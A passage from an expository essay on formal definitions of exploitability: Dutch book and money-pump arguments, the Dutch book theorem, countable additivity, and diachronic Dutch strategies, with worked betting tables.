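# Formal definitions of exploitability for agents with probabilistic beliefs, and the Dutch book arguments behind them

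## Beliefs as prices, and what it means to be money-pumped

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at its own prices, that together lose the agent money however things turn out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced the idea to the theory of belief in a 1926 paper, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Both used it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, since a bettor can make a certain profit from anyone whose beliefs violate them. Later authors extended the reasoning to bets spread over time and to rules for revising beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied it to reasoners that are still working out the logical consequences of what they know. Each extension brought a new definition of exploitability. The definitions classify some agents differently, and it is not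 obvious that any of them matches what people ordinarily mean when they call someone easy to exploit.

### Prices for beliefs

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences can be expressed as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence *x* in the proposition expects the ticket to pay *x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0, which is $*x*. This is the agent's fair price, the most it should pay for the ticket and the least it should accept for one. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the simplest case, in which an agent with credence ½ in heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compare measuring a credence this way to weighing iron on a balance. The price at which the agent is indifferent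 between buying and selling corresponds to the point of balance, and the $1 stake corresponds to the standard kilogram.

The seller of a ticket takes the price now and owes $1 if the proposition turns out true. More generally, with a stake of *s* dollars and a credence of *q*, the buyer gains *s*(1 − *q*) if the proposition is true and loses *sq* if it is false. A negative *s* turns the buyer into a seller. The bookie is whoever chooses which tickets change hands and in which direction. The agent posts the odds, which, as Hájek points out, is the reverse of a racetrack, where the bookie posts them.

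All this assumes that the agent will buy or sell any ticket at a price equal to its credence. Real people don't behave like that. Someone short of the bus fare home may sensibly take a poor gamble for a chance at the fare. Someone who is nearly certain they will make no bets today should not pay 90 cents for a ticket on that proposition, since buying the ticket makes it false. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses cases like these to reject the idea that a credence is just a disposition to bet. The formal theory mostly excludes such cases by assuming that agents care only about money, value every dollar equally, and trade on matters that their trades do not affect.

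### Two agents who lose

The original money pump story comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. A department head can offer Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because in each case the prestige outweighs the small difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because the larger difference in pay outweighs the rank. His preferences therefore form a cycle. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate for a small payment, and then from associate to full for another $25. The head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers him that job for one more payment. Mr. S. ends up in the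 job he started with, having paid three times.

The other agent has ordinary preferences but odd credences. Before a coin toss, it has credence 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads. The bookie buys one ticket on heads and one on not-heads from the agent.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin does not land heads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives for the two tickets | +2/3 | +2/3 |
| Agent pays on the heads ticket | −1 | 0 |
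| Agent pays on the not-heads ticket | 0 | −1 |
| Net result | −1/3 | −1/3 |

If the agent had priced both tickets at 0.6, the bookie would have sold them to the agent instead, collecting $1.20 and paying back $1. Only prices that add up to exactly 1 are safe against this pair of bets. This is a special case of the Dutch book theorem, which ties avoiding a sure loss to the laws of probability in general.

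### Why the loss looks like the agent's fault

People lose money all the time without anything being wrong with their beliefs or preferences. Five features make these two losses different.

1. The loss is certain.
2. The agent accepts every step by its own lights.
3. The bookie needs no knowledge that the agent lacks.
4. The bookie can do it again.
5. The agent could have avoided it.

The certainty of the loss distinguishes a defect in the agent from an ordinary mistake about the world. Suppose that the coin is fair and that a different agent prices heads at 1/3 and not-heads at 2/3. A bookie who buys its heads tickets makes 1/6 of a dollar per toss on average, but loses money whenever the coin lands tails. No combination of bets at those prices makes money on both heads and tails. This agent is wrong about the coin, whereas the prices of the 1/3-and-1/3 agent are faulty whatever the coin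 is like. A loss is certain only relative to a range of possible outcomes, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* observes that the phrase "sure loss" leaves open what kind of necessity is meant, and whether the agent must be able to foresee the loss. The choice matters because, as Hájek notes, a rational person may be less than sure that water is H₂O, even though a bet that it is something else loses in every metaphysically possible world.

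Requiring the agent to accept each trade rules out losses by theft or force. The agent is indifferent to a bet at exactly its fair price, but the bookie can usually offer a better price and still profit. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives the example of Joachim, who has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. He will pay £50 for a bet that returns £100 if she is both, and he will sell for £40 a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. He values these bets at £60 and £30, so he expects to gain £10 from each deal. Together, the deals guarantee him a loss of at least £10, because he pays £50 and receives only £40. If Sarah is both, the two £100 payments cancel, and if she is not an astrophysicist, neither bet pays. If she is an astrophysicist but not a climate activist, he loses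 another £100.

The bookie who bought the two coin tickets needed to know only what the agent charged, not how the coin would land. A bookie who knew how it would land could take money from anyone, which would show nothing about the victim. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore bars the exploiter from relying on knowledge about what will happen that is unavailable to the agent. He also notes an alternative from Rachael Briggs, who takes the crucial requirement to be that the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), which studies bets with an agent who loses her memory between offers, imposes a rule similar to Gustafsson's, that the experimenter must never choose bets using information the agent lacks. When the agent can lose her memory, it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as the two having the same information.

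The money pump gets its name from repetition. Mr. S. ends where he began, so the department head can start over. The coin bettor can be pumped only if it posts the same prices before the next toss, which the definition of a Dutch book doesn't require. A Dutch book's guaranteed loss can instead be increased by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that the loss can be made arbitrarily large by multiplying every stake by the same constant, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) caps the total amount wagered to keep the guaranteed profit finite. A large loss is not equivalent to a repeated one, because years of repetition require an agent that never changes its ways, and a single enormous loss can befall even an agent that would have learned from a small one.

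Avoidability is the subtlest of the five. A loss counts against an agent only if the agent could have done something that would have left it better off. Hájek remarks that those who violate a given norm will eventually die, but this is hardly a reason to obey the norm, since those who obey it will die too. Gustafsson includes avoidability in his definition, under which a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance the whole decision problem it faced.

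The simple pump fails by that strict standard. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds A and knows that three offers are coming: swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A minus a small fee. Reasoning backwards, it can see that it would accept the last offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A minus the fee. If, as is plausible, it prefers C to A minus the fee, it takes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

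But *Money-Pump Arguments* also contains a version that works even on an agent with foresight, the Upfront Money Pump, in which the request for money comes first. The agent holds A and may pay a small fee to keep it and end the offers. If it refuses, it may swap A for B, and if it refuses that, it may swap A for C. The agent foresees that it would take C at the final offer. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer in effect a choice between B and A minus the fee, so it pays. Refusing all three offers would have left it with A for free, but it cannot trust its later preferences to let it refuse. A longer chain of such offers costs an agent more than $1,000,000 if small sweeteners don't change its preferences.

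Formal definitions of exploitability keep some of the five features and drop others. A Dutch book requires that the loss be certain and that the agent accept every step, but it may happen only once. Under the logical induction criterion, the loss need not be certain. An agent is exploitable if an efficiently computable trading strategy can have unlimited possible winnings and limited possible losses. We can judge any such definition by which of the five features it keeps, and by whether the ones it drops were what made the agent look foolish.

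### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book exposes a fault in the coin bettor's credences, while a money pump exposes a fault in Mr. S.'s preferences. Neither fault implies the other. Mr. S. might price tickets on every horse race coherently, and the coin bettor might rank the three jobs without a cycle. Dutch book arguments therefore support only the conclusion that credences should be probabilities, and money pump arguments only the conclusion that preferences should not be cyclic.

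The literature uses the term "Dutch book" loosely. Wakker, in *History of the Term Dutch Book*, could not trace the name's origin and finds that modern authors mostly use it informally, for principles about decisions that unfold over time. Gustafsson classifies Dutch book arguments as money-pump arguments that concern credences. Others extend the term beyond credences, as the 1985 lecture *On the Role of "Dutch Books" in the Theory of Choice Under Risk* does in its title. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, apply it to any sequence of trades that strictly reduces a consumer's endowment. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a "no Dutch book" criterion behind expected utility theory, which is a theory of preference. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, avoids the term and calls an agent exploitable if a series of trades would bring it a guaranteed loss of something it values,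 a definition that covers both credences and preferences.

The two faults are easy to confuse because they are closely related once credences are treated as prices. Selling a heads ticket for 1/3 has the same effect on an agent's wealth as buying a not-heads ticket for 2/3. The coin bettor will do the former, yet says that a not-heads ticket is worth 1/3. It therefore gives the same bet two values, depending on how the bet is described. Ramsey, in a passage that Hájek quotes, objects to this dependence on how an offer is framed, and adds almost as an afterthought that "a cunning better" could profit from it. On this reading, the double valuation is the underlying fault, and the lost money is a symptom of it.

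### Exploitable in theory and in practice

An agent is exploitable in the formal sense if there exists a set of bets at its prices that guarantees it a loss, even if it has no real chance of losing, as the word would suggest in ordinary speech. The coin bettor may never meet a bookie, and if it does, it can decline to play. It may even profit, because an agent that sells both tickets at 1/3 each will also buy both at that price, and a bookie who sold them to it would give it a certain gain of a third of a dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this symmetry and concludes that openness to a sure loss cannot by itself show irrationality.

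A Dutch book guarantees the bookie a profit only if every bet in it goes through. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes an agent with credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. The credences add up to slightly less than 1, so a Dutch book exists. If each credence independently has a 99% chance of producing the matching bet, the agent makes all 1,000 bets about once in 23,000 attempts. Markets can also protect exploitable agents. Laibson and Yariv prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer goes through a sequence of trades that strictly shrinks her endowment, even if a monopolist could have exploited her preferences.

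An agent can also lose money on average without violating the Dutch book standard. The agent that priced a fair coin at 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for not-heads has coherent prices, but if it never revises them, a bookie who buys one heads ticket before every toss can expect to be about $167 ahead after a thousand tosses. The expected gain keeps growing as long as the agent can pay.

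## Sure loss at a single time: the Dutch book theorem

The coin bettor loses because its prices for heads and not-heads do not add up to 1. The Dutch book theorem extends this diagnosis to every set of prices that departs from the laws of probability, for an agent that makes all its bets at once. Write P(A) for the agent's fair price for a $1 ticket on A. The prices are probabilities if they satisfy three axioms:

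- Non-negativity: P(A) is never below 0.
- Normalization: P(A) = 1 whenever A is a tautology, a statement such as "it will rain or it won't" that is true by its logical form alone.
- Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

According to the theorem, if an agent's prices violate any of these axioms, there is a finite set of bets at those prices on which the agent loses money in every possible outcome. De Finetti called prices coherent if no such set of bets exists, and incoherent otherwise.

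### A book for each axiom

Suppose the agent prices a ticket at minus 10 cents. It then pays the bookie 10 cents to take the ticket and still owes a dollar if the proposition is true, so it loses at least 10 cents. If the agent prices a tautology at 90 cents, the bookie buys that ticket and is certain to collect a dollar, gaining 10 cents. If the agent prices the tautology at $1.10, the bookie sells it the ticket and pays out a dollar, again gaining 10 cents.

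Each of these books needs only one ticket, but a book against an agent that violates additivity needs three. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B are mutually exclusive. Let A and B be wins for two horses in the same race. The bookie sells the agent a ticket on each horse and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent.

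| | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays for the tickets on A and B | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Agent receives for the ticket on "A or B" | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Agent collects on its two tickets | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Agent pays out on the ticket it sold | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The tickets' payoffs cancel whoever wins, so the agent loses the difference between the prices. If it had priced "A or B" at more than 0.6, the bookie would have reversed all three trades. The coin bettor's prices also violate at least one of the axioms. "Heads or not-heads" is a tautology. Pricing it at 1 violates additivity, because 1/3 and 1/3 do not sum to 1, and pricing it at 2/3 violates normalization.

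De Finetti used the same method for conditional bets. A conditional ticket on A given B pays $1 if both are true and nothing if only B is true, and the seller refunds the price if B is false. Its coherent price is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Suppose an agent prices B at 0.6, not-B at 0.4 and "A and B" at 0.3, but prices the conditional ticket at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The bookie buys the conditional ticket from the agent for 40 cents. He then sells the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 30 cents and a ticket that pays 40 cents if B is false for 16 cents. If A and B are both true, the agent wins $1 and owes $1. If B is false, the agent wins 40 cents and refunds 40 cents. If B is true and A is false, no ticket pays. The agent has spent 46 cents and received 40, so it loses 6 cents in every case.

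### Why coherent prices are safe

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. The Dutch book theorem would not be a reason to have coherent prices if coherent agents could be guaranteed a loss too.

To prove this, let P be a probability function, and take a bet with stake *s* on a proposition priced at its probability *q* under P. The buyer gains *s*(1 − *q*) with probability *q* and loses *sq* with probability 1 − *q*. The buyer's expected gain is therefore *qs*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)*sq*, which is zero, and so is the seller's. The expected gain from several bets is the sum of their expected gains, so a finite package of such bets also has zero expected gain. But a package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, because an average of negative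 numbers is negative, so no such package exists. If the bookie offers the agent better prices than its fair ones, the expected gain is positive and the conclusion still holds.

We use the assumption that there are finitely many bets when we add up the expected gains. The sum of the expected gains always equals the expected total gain for finitely many bets, but it may not for infinitely many.

The theorem and its converse must also use the same set of possible outcomes. Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "if *b* has *F*, then something has *F*", which is a logical truth but not a tautology of propositional logic. An agent could price it at 90 cents without violating normalization as stated above, and a bookie who bought the ticket would always collect. One can strengthen the axiom to cover all logical truths, though no reasoner with limited time can recognize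 them all, or one can decide not to count the loss as sure. Both options make the theorem and its converse true, but they differ on which agents count as exploitable.

A coherent agent can still accept bets that can lose but cannot win. If it gives probability zero to something that might happen, it will sell a ticket on it for nothing. Shimony showed in 1955 that an agent can avoid such "semi-Dutch books" only by reserving certainty for what follows logically from its evidence. Hájek points out that this stricter standard conflicts with conditioning, the usual rule for learning from evidence, under which an agent becomes certain of whatever it learns. He also argues that a semi-Dutch book reveals no inconsistency, since the agent can admit that the losing outcome is logically possible while being certain that it will not occur.

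### From prices to beliefs

The theorem is about prices, and says nothing about what anyone ought to believe. To get from it to the conclusion that credences should be probabilities, one needs an argument along these lines, which follows Hájek's with one hidden assumption made explicit:

1. An agent's credences match the prices at which it will buy and sell.
2. If those prices violate the axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses in every outcome.
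3. An agent that finds each bet in the set acceptable finds the whole set acceptable, so it is open to a sure loss.
4. An agent that is open to a sure loss is irrational, given that coherent agents are not.

Only the claim about prices and bets in step 2 is a theorem. Philosophers have disputed all the rest.

Credences and prices can differ for many reasons besides the bus fares and self-defeating bets already described. Ramsey noticed that people may not want to bother with very small bets. Vineberg cites Rowbottom's point that a seller gets the money now and may have to pay later, while a buyer pays now and may collect later, so a price that suits one may not suit the other. The price of a conditional bet can also differ from the conditional credence. In an example that Hájek adapts from Howson, you think it unlikely that you will ever know that the CIA is spying on you, given that it is,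 because the agency is good at hiding. But you would pay a high price for a bet that you will know, conditional on the CIA spying on you, because by the time anyone has established that it is, you will know.

One response is to state the stakes in utility instead of dollars. Hájek objects that the usual definition of utility relies on a representation theorem, by which anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as though maximizing expected utility relative to some probability function. If we accept those conditions, we already have an argument for probabilities and don't need the Dutch book argument.

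The assumption about prices may already contain part of the conclusion. Vineberg credits Hedden with noticing that the standard way of valuing a bet presupposes that the agent's credence in not-H is 1 minus its credence in H. The coin bettor violates this, because it has credence 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads. If it sells a heads ticket for 1/3, it loses 2/3 if the coin lands heads and gains 1/3 if not. Weighting each result by the agent's actual credence in it gives −2/9 + 1/9, or −1/9, so the agent declines to sell. By this method its fair price for either ticket is 1/2, and a bookie who buys both at that price makes nothing, even though the agent's credences are still incoherent.

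### Are acceptable bets acceptable together?

The Dutch books against negative prices and mispriced tautologies use a single ticket. The book against violations of additivity uses several, and it works only if the agent values a set of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each, an assumption called the package principle. Two tickets, one on each of two horses in a race, pay in the same circumstances as a single ticket on either horse winning, so if the pair is worth the sum of the two tickets' prices, the single ticket must be too.

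Vineberg describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would risk $2 on either of two wagers for a chance to win enough to buy a newspaper, but he won't take both, because he might then have to walk home. There is nothing wrong with his beliefs or his priorities. Hájek gives a case where the difficulty is not about money. You are confident that Labour will win the election and that your wife is in a good mood, but she hates it when you bet on politics, so betting on Labour makes the bet on her mood worse.

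An obvious repair is to exclude bets that interfere with each other in this way. Hájek objects that an agent might have incoherent credences only in propositions for which every Dutch book involves some interference, and the argument would then not apply to that agent. A possible answer in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is that if consistency is a requirement on beliefs of every kind, it should not have special rules for beliefs that our bets happen not to affect. It is then enough to show that incoherence is irrational for propositions that betting doesn't affect. This answer seems right for the wife's mood, but it doesn't help with the bus fare, which has nothing to do with the subject of the bets.

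De Finetti knew that the package principle was strictly false. According to *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024), de Finetti called it "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk" and defended it as an approximation. The finite axioms and the rule for conditional probability require at most three bets, and if the stakes are small, a person's valuation of money is close enough to linear. This defence is reasonable for a book of three tickets, but it doesn't support a book of infinitely many, as de Finetti also concluded.

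### Sure losses and sure gains

An agent that would accept the whole package may never meet anyone who offers it. Hájek compares this to a trip to Venice. You risk a painful death in Venice only if you go there, but this is hardly a reason to stay at home. Whether to go depends on how likely you think the danger is, and the laws of probability do not determine how many crooked bookies an agent should expect. A sure loss is also not always the worst option, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

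Turning the argument into a game makes the danger part of the setup. In a version that Hájek takes from Seidenfeld, the agent must post a number for each of a finite set of outcomes, and an opponent, the Dutchman, then chooses the size and direction of every bet. The agent's score is its result in the outcome that is best for it. The Dutchman can always keep the score from exceeding zero by setting every stake to zero. He can push it below zero if and only if the agent's numbers violate the probability axioms.

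Posting incoherent prices is plainly a mistake in this game, but it is less clear that having incoherent credences is. Vineberg describes someone who must post a price for a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A credence of 1/2 fits her evidence, but posting 1/2 exposes her to a sure loss, whereas if she posts 0 or 1 she may be right and lose nothing. She might therefore do better to post a price that differs from her credence.

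Hájek builds a parallel argument about sure gains, which he calls the Czech book argument, from the possibility that a generous bookie reverses the bets. Some set of bets at your prices makes you money in every outcome if and only if your credences violate the axioms. So, by the reasoning of the Dutch book argument, you ought to violate the axioms.

Hájek's own repair, which Vineberg reports, is to consider every bet that the agent should accept, including those at prices better than its fair price. Incoherent agents remain open to sure losses, because the bets in the original Dutch book still qualify. Coherent agents remain safe, because every bet they accept has an expected gain of at least zero. But coherent agents can now have sure gains as well. Someone who values tickets on heads and tails at 50 cents each will buy both at 40 cents and make 20 cents however the coin lands. So both kinds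 of agent can have sure gains, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

This breaks the symmetry between the two arguments, but it doesn't make the loss any more likely. An incoherent agent surrounded by generous bookies would still get rich. Even if the agent were sure to lose, that might show only that its beliefs were imprudent to hold, not that anything was wrong with them as beliefs about the world. Hájek recalls Christensen's example of the Bayesian Thought Police, who torture anyone whose credences violate the axioms. Such credences would then be foolish to have, but only because of the torture.

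### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Skyrms and Armendt take Ramsey's complaint about framing to be the whole point of the argument, and the bookie to be a way of dramatizing it. For Skyrms, the laws of probability are conditions for valuing betting arrangements consistently "no matter how described". Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different valuations at once, where both guide choice. The agent at the horse race assigns a value of 50 cents to one ticket that pays if either horse wins, but 60 cents to a pair of tickets that amounts to the same bet. If that is the fault, the agent has it even if they refuse to bet or meet only generous bookies.

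The divided-mind diagnosis suits additivity better than normalization. Vineberg considers someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard that it has been proved. She violates normalization if it covers all necessary truths, but she has given the proposition only one value, and it is hard to identify a second value that conflicts with it. Hájek adds that logically equivalent sentences are still distinct, and that failing to see their equivalence may be a lack of omniscience rather than a contradiction. Even in the horse race, the two valuations conflict only if the pair of tickets is worth the sum of their prices. Someone who rejects this package principle, as Schick and Maher do, will deny that the valuations conflict.

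Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, has a different complaint. If someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will either rain or snow, something is wrong with his beliefs. It seems odd to locate the problem in his preferences about bets, since it would remain even if he had no preferences. Christensen therefore drops the idea that having a credence involves being disposed to bet. He proposes instead that a credence justifies, or "sanctions as fair", the corresponding odds, other things being equal. If someone can work out in advance, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and if one person's beliefs sanction all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs. Christensen doesn't present this as a proof, but he thinks it intuitively supports treating the probability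 axioms as the equivalent of logical consistency for degrees of belief.

The bus passenger is a problem here too, since his beliefs may sanction each of two bets without sanctioning both together. In 2004 Christensen responded by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reaches the same conclusion by elimination. Any incoherent agent has a possible counterpart with the same beliefs that wants only money and always maximizes its expected gain. The counterpart will accept a Dutch book, which is irrational. Its desires are peculiar but consistent, and it acts on them correctly, so the irrationality must come from its beliefs.

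Vineberg's objection to Christensen applies to both versions. Beliefs sanction a bet only when combined with some way of valuing the outcomes, so the argument shows a defect only in the combination. The same beliefs might be harmless in someone with other preferences. Maher makes a related objection to Howson and Urbach, who identify a person's credences with the odds she regards as fair. They try to explain fairness using a basic notion of advantage, without mentioning preference or utility, and Maher argues that they fail.

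Vineberg concludes only that if an agent's credences determine how it values bets in the standard way, then incoherence is a defect in its valuations. This is weaker than most defenders of the argument wanted, because people can have beliefs that are not connected to bets in this way. But it is enough for a definition of exploitability. When we model an agent as posting prices and trading any combination of tickets at those prices, we stipulate both the connection between credences and bets and the package principle.

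### Infinitely many bets

Countable additivity extends the addition rule to infinite lists. If no two of A₁, A₂, A₃, … can both be true, the probability that one of them is true must equal the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + … Much of modern probability theory depends on this axiom, including the usual proof of the strong law of large numbers. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives the Dutch book against an agent that satisfies the finite axioms but not this one. Such an agent must price a ticket on "one of them is true" above the infinite sum. The bookie sells it that ticket and buys from it a ticket on every item in the list, so the agent pays more than it receives. It never recovers the difference, because it wins a dollar and owes a dollar if one item is true, and no ticket pays if none is.

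De Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number. In such a lottery, each ticket has the same chance of winning, which must be zero because infinitely many copies of any positive number add up to more than 1. Countable additivity would then make the probability that some ticket wins zero, although one is certain to win. The axiom therefore forces us to concentrate nearly all the probability on finitely many tickets, and de Finetti thought a purely formal axiom should not impose such a bias. He accepted that an agent who prices every ticket at zero is open to an infinite book, because it gives away all the tickets and then owes a dollar to whoever holds the winning one. But he defined coherence so that only finite books count.

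Infinite books also exist against agents that satisfy every axiom, including countable additivity, so there is a reason for his rule besides protecting his lottery. McGee published the first of these books in 1999. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which Bill meets a stranger named Ivan, who is about to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Ivan offers Bill an infinite series of bets, starting with these four.

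| | First tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 | First tails on toss 4 | Never tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 | |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$1 | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 | 0 | 0 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −$22 | +$45 | 0 | $0.0625 |
| All bets in the infinite series | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | |

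Bill takes every bet because each one favours him, and Ivan then tells him to hand over a dollar without tossing the coin. Had Bill stopped after four bets, he would have won $45 if the first tails came on toss 4. The fifth bet cancels that prize and offers a larger, less likely one. The full series has no last bet, so every prize gets cancelled. The expected gains of the separate bets add up to $2, but the whole series is certain to lose $1. The proof of the converse had to exclude this failure of addition.

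Arntzenius and colleagues blame the package principle, which they think fails for infinite packages even when nothing is uncertain. In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. For each piece, she is better off taking it, whatever she does about the others. Yet taking all of them is a disaster. If she decides about all the pieces at once, she should take some large finite number, although there is no best number. If she decides one by one and cannot commit herself in advance, she may be expelled without having made any irrational choice. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have "no force whatsoever in infinite cases".

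Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects their view that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the agent could have avoided it by binding itself. He argues that this view has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory. We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the narrower question about the axioms. If Bill can decide about all of Ivan's bets together, he can refuse some of them without changing his opinion of the coin. If he made a mistake, it was to assume that infinitely many bets, each good on its own, would also be good together.

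Lopez-Wild thinks this excuses the lottery agent too easily. The possible prizes in Ivan's series grow without limit, whereas the lottery agent never owes more than a dollar, however many tickets it has given away. The statistician David Freedman proved that if we admit only infinite books whose running totals stay within some fixed bound, countably additive agents are safe from sure loss and all others are not. An agent can therefore avoid such books by obeying the axiom, as a Dutch book argument requires. Lopez-Wild also states the restriction as a requirement that the expected gains of the finite parts approach the expected gain of the whole. But the lottery book fails that test by the agent's own credences, since every finite part has an expected gain of zero and the whole loses a dollar. The fixed bound does separate the lottery from Ivan's series. Lopez-Wild defends it on the practical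 ground that no real bettor has unlimited cash, but no real bettor can make infinitely many bets either.

It is doubtful that a loss of this kind is exploitation. Nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets, so we should ask what the bookie has if he stops early. If Ivan stops after four bets, Bill will lose $1 with probability 7/8 and win $45 with probability 1/16, for an average gain of about $1.94 at Ivan's expense. A bookie who stops after collecting a million free lottery tickets does better, because he might win a dollar and cannot lose anything. But he has no guaranteed profit, and the agent is certain that the winning number will be higher than a million. This is a semi-Dutch book, and an agent can be open to one while satisfying every axiom. Neither book exploits anyone in the ordinary sense, in which someone ends up with the agent's money.

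The lottery agent is in more danger if it can learn something between bets. Howson describes an example that Lester Dubins sent to de Finetti. A screen will display a natural number, and the agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about its source. On one, the source is a fair infinite lottery. On the other, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Any number that appears had probability zero on the lottery hypothesis and positive probability on the other, so the agent knows before it looks that conditioning on the number will make it certain that the lottery hypothesis is false. De Finetti replied that such results seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. Howson thinks they are close to a contradiction, and proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity to block them: if each of a countable list of propositions has probability 1, so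 does the claim that they are all true. Since each ticket in the lottery is certain to lose, the rule would make it certain that they all lose, so the lottery is inadmissible.

De Finetti's restriction to finite books does not protect the agent here. Before the number appears, the bookie sells the agent a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the lottery hypothesis is true. Afterwards the agent considers the ticket worthless, so the bookie takes it back for nothing and has made 50 cents with two trades.

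## Sure loss across time: betting against a known updating rule

The Dutch book theorem covers prices that an agent posts at one time. It determines the price the agent must charge today for a conditional ticket on A given E, but doesn't limit the price it may charge for A tomorrow, after learning that E is true. Dubins's screen showed that a bookie can profit by trading with an agent both before and after it learns something, so a definition of exploitability should cover such trades too.

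A loss on trades at different times does not by itself reveal a fault. Fuchs and Schack (2012), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, describe an investor who buys 500 shares at $20, changes his mind about the market overnight, and sells them at $18. He is $1,000 poorer, but he has only cut his losses. Buying would have been foolish if he had been certain he would sell at $18 the next day. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, makes the same point about bets. An agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true. New evidence lowers its credence to 0.4, so it pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is false. It has now spent $1.20 to receive $1. But the evidence might have raised its credence instead, and then it would not have bought the second ticket.

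A Dutch strategy is a plan, fixed in advance, for offering an agent bets at different times so that the agent loses money in every possible outcome. Later offers may depend on what happens in the meantime, as in "if E is true, buy a ticket on A". The agent must be willing to accept each bet at the price it posts at the time of the offer. The bookie may learn whatever the agent learns, but no more.

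### The Lewis–Teller strategy

The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch strategy against agents that plan to update in any way other than by conditioning. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis, whose own version appeared in 1999. For example, let E be "tonight's forecast is for rain" and A be "it will rain tomorrow". The agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.4 in "A and E", so its credence in A given E is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. But it plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 in A if it learns E.

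Before the forecast, the bookie sells the agent three tickets at its fair prices:

1. A ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true, for 40 cents.
2. A ticket that pays 80 cents if E is false, for 40 cents.
3. A ticket that pays 20 cents if E is true, for 10 cents.

If the forecast is for rain, the bookie buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent for 60 cents, its new fair price. Otherwise he does nothing more.

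| | Rain forecast, and it rains | Rain forecast, but no rain | No rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays for the three tickets | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Agent collects on ticket 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent collects on ticket 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Agent collects on ticket 3 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Agent receives for the ticket on A | +0.60 | +0.60 | no trade |
| Agent pays out on the ticket on A | −1 | 0 | no trade |
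| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

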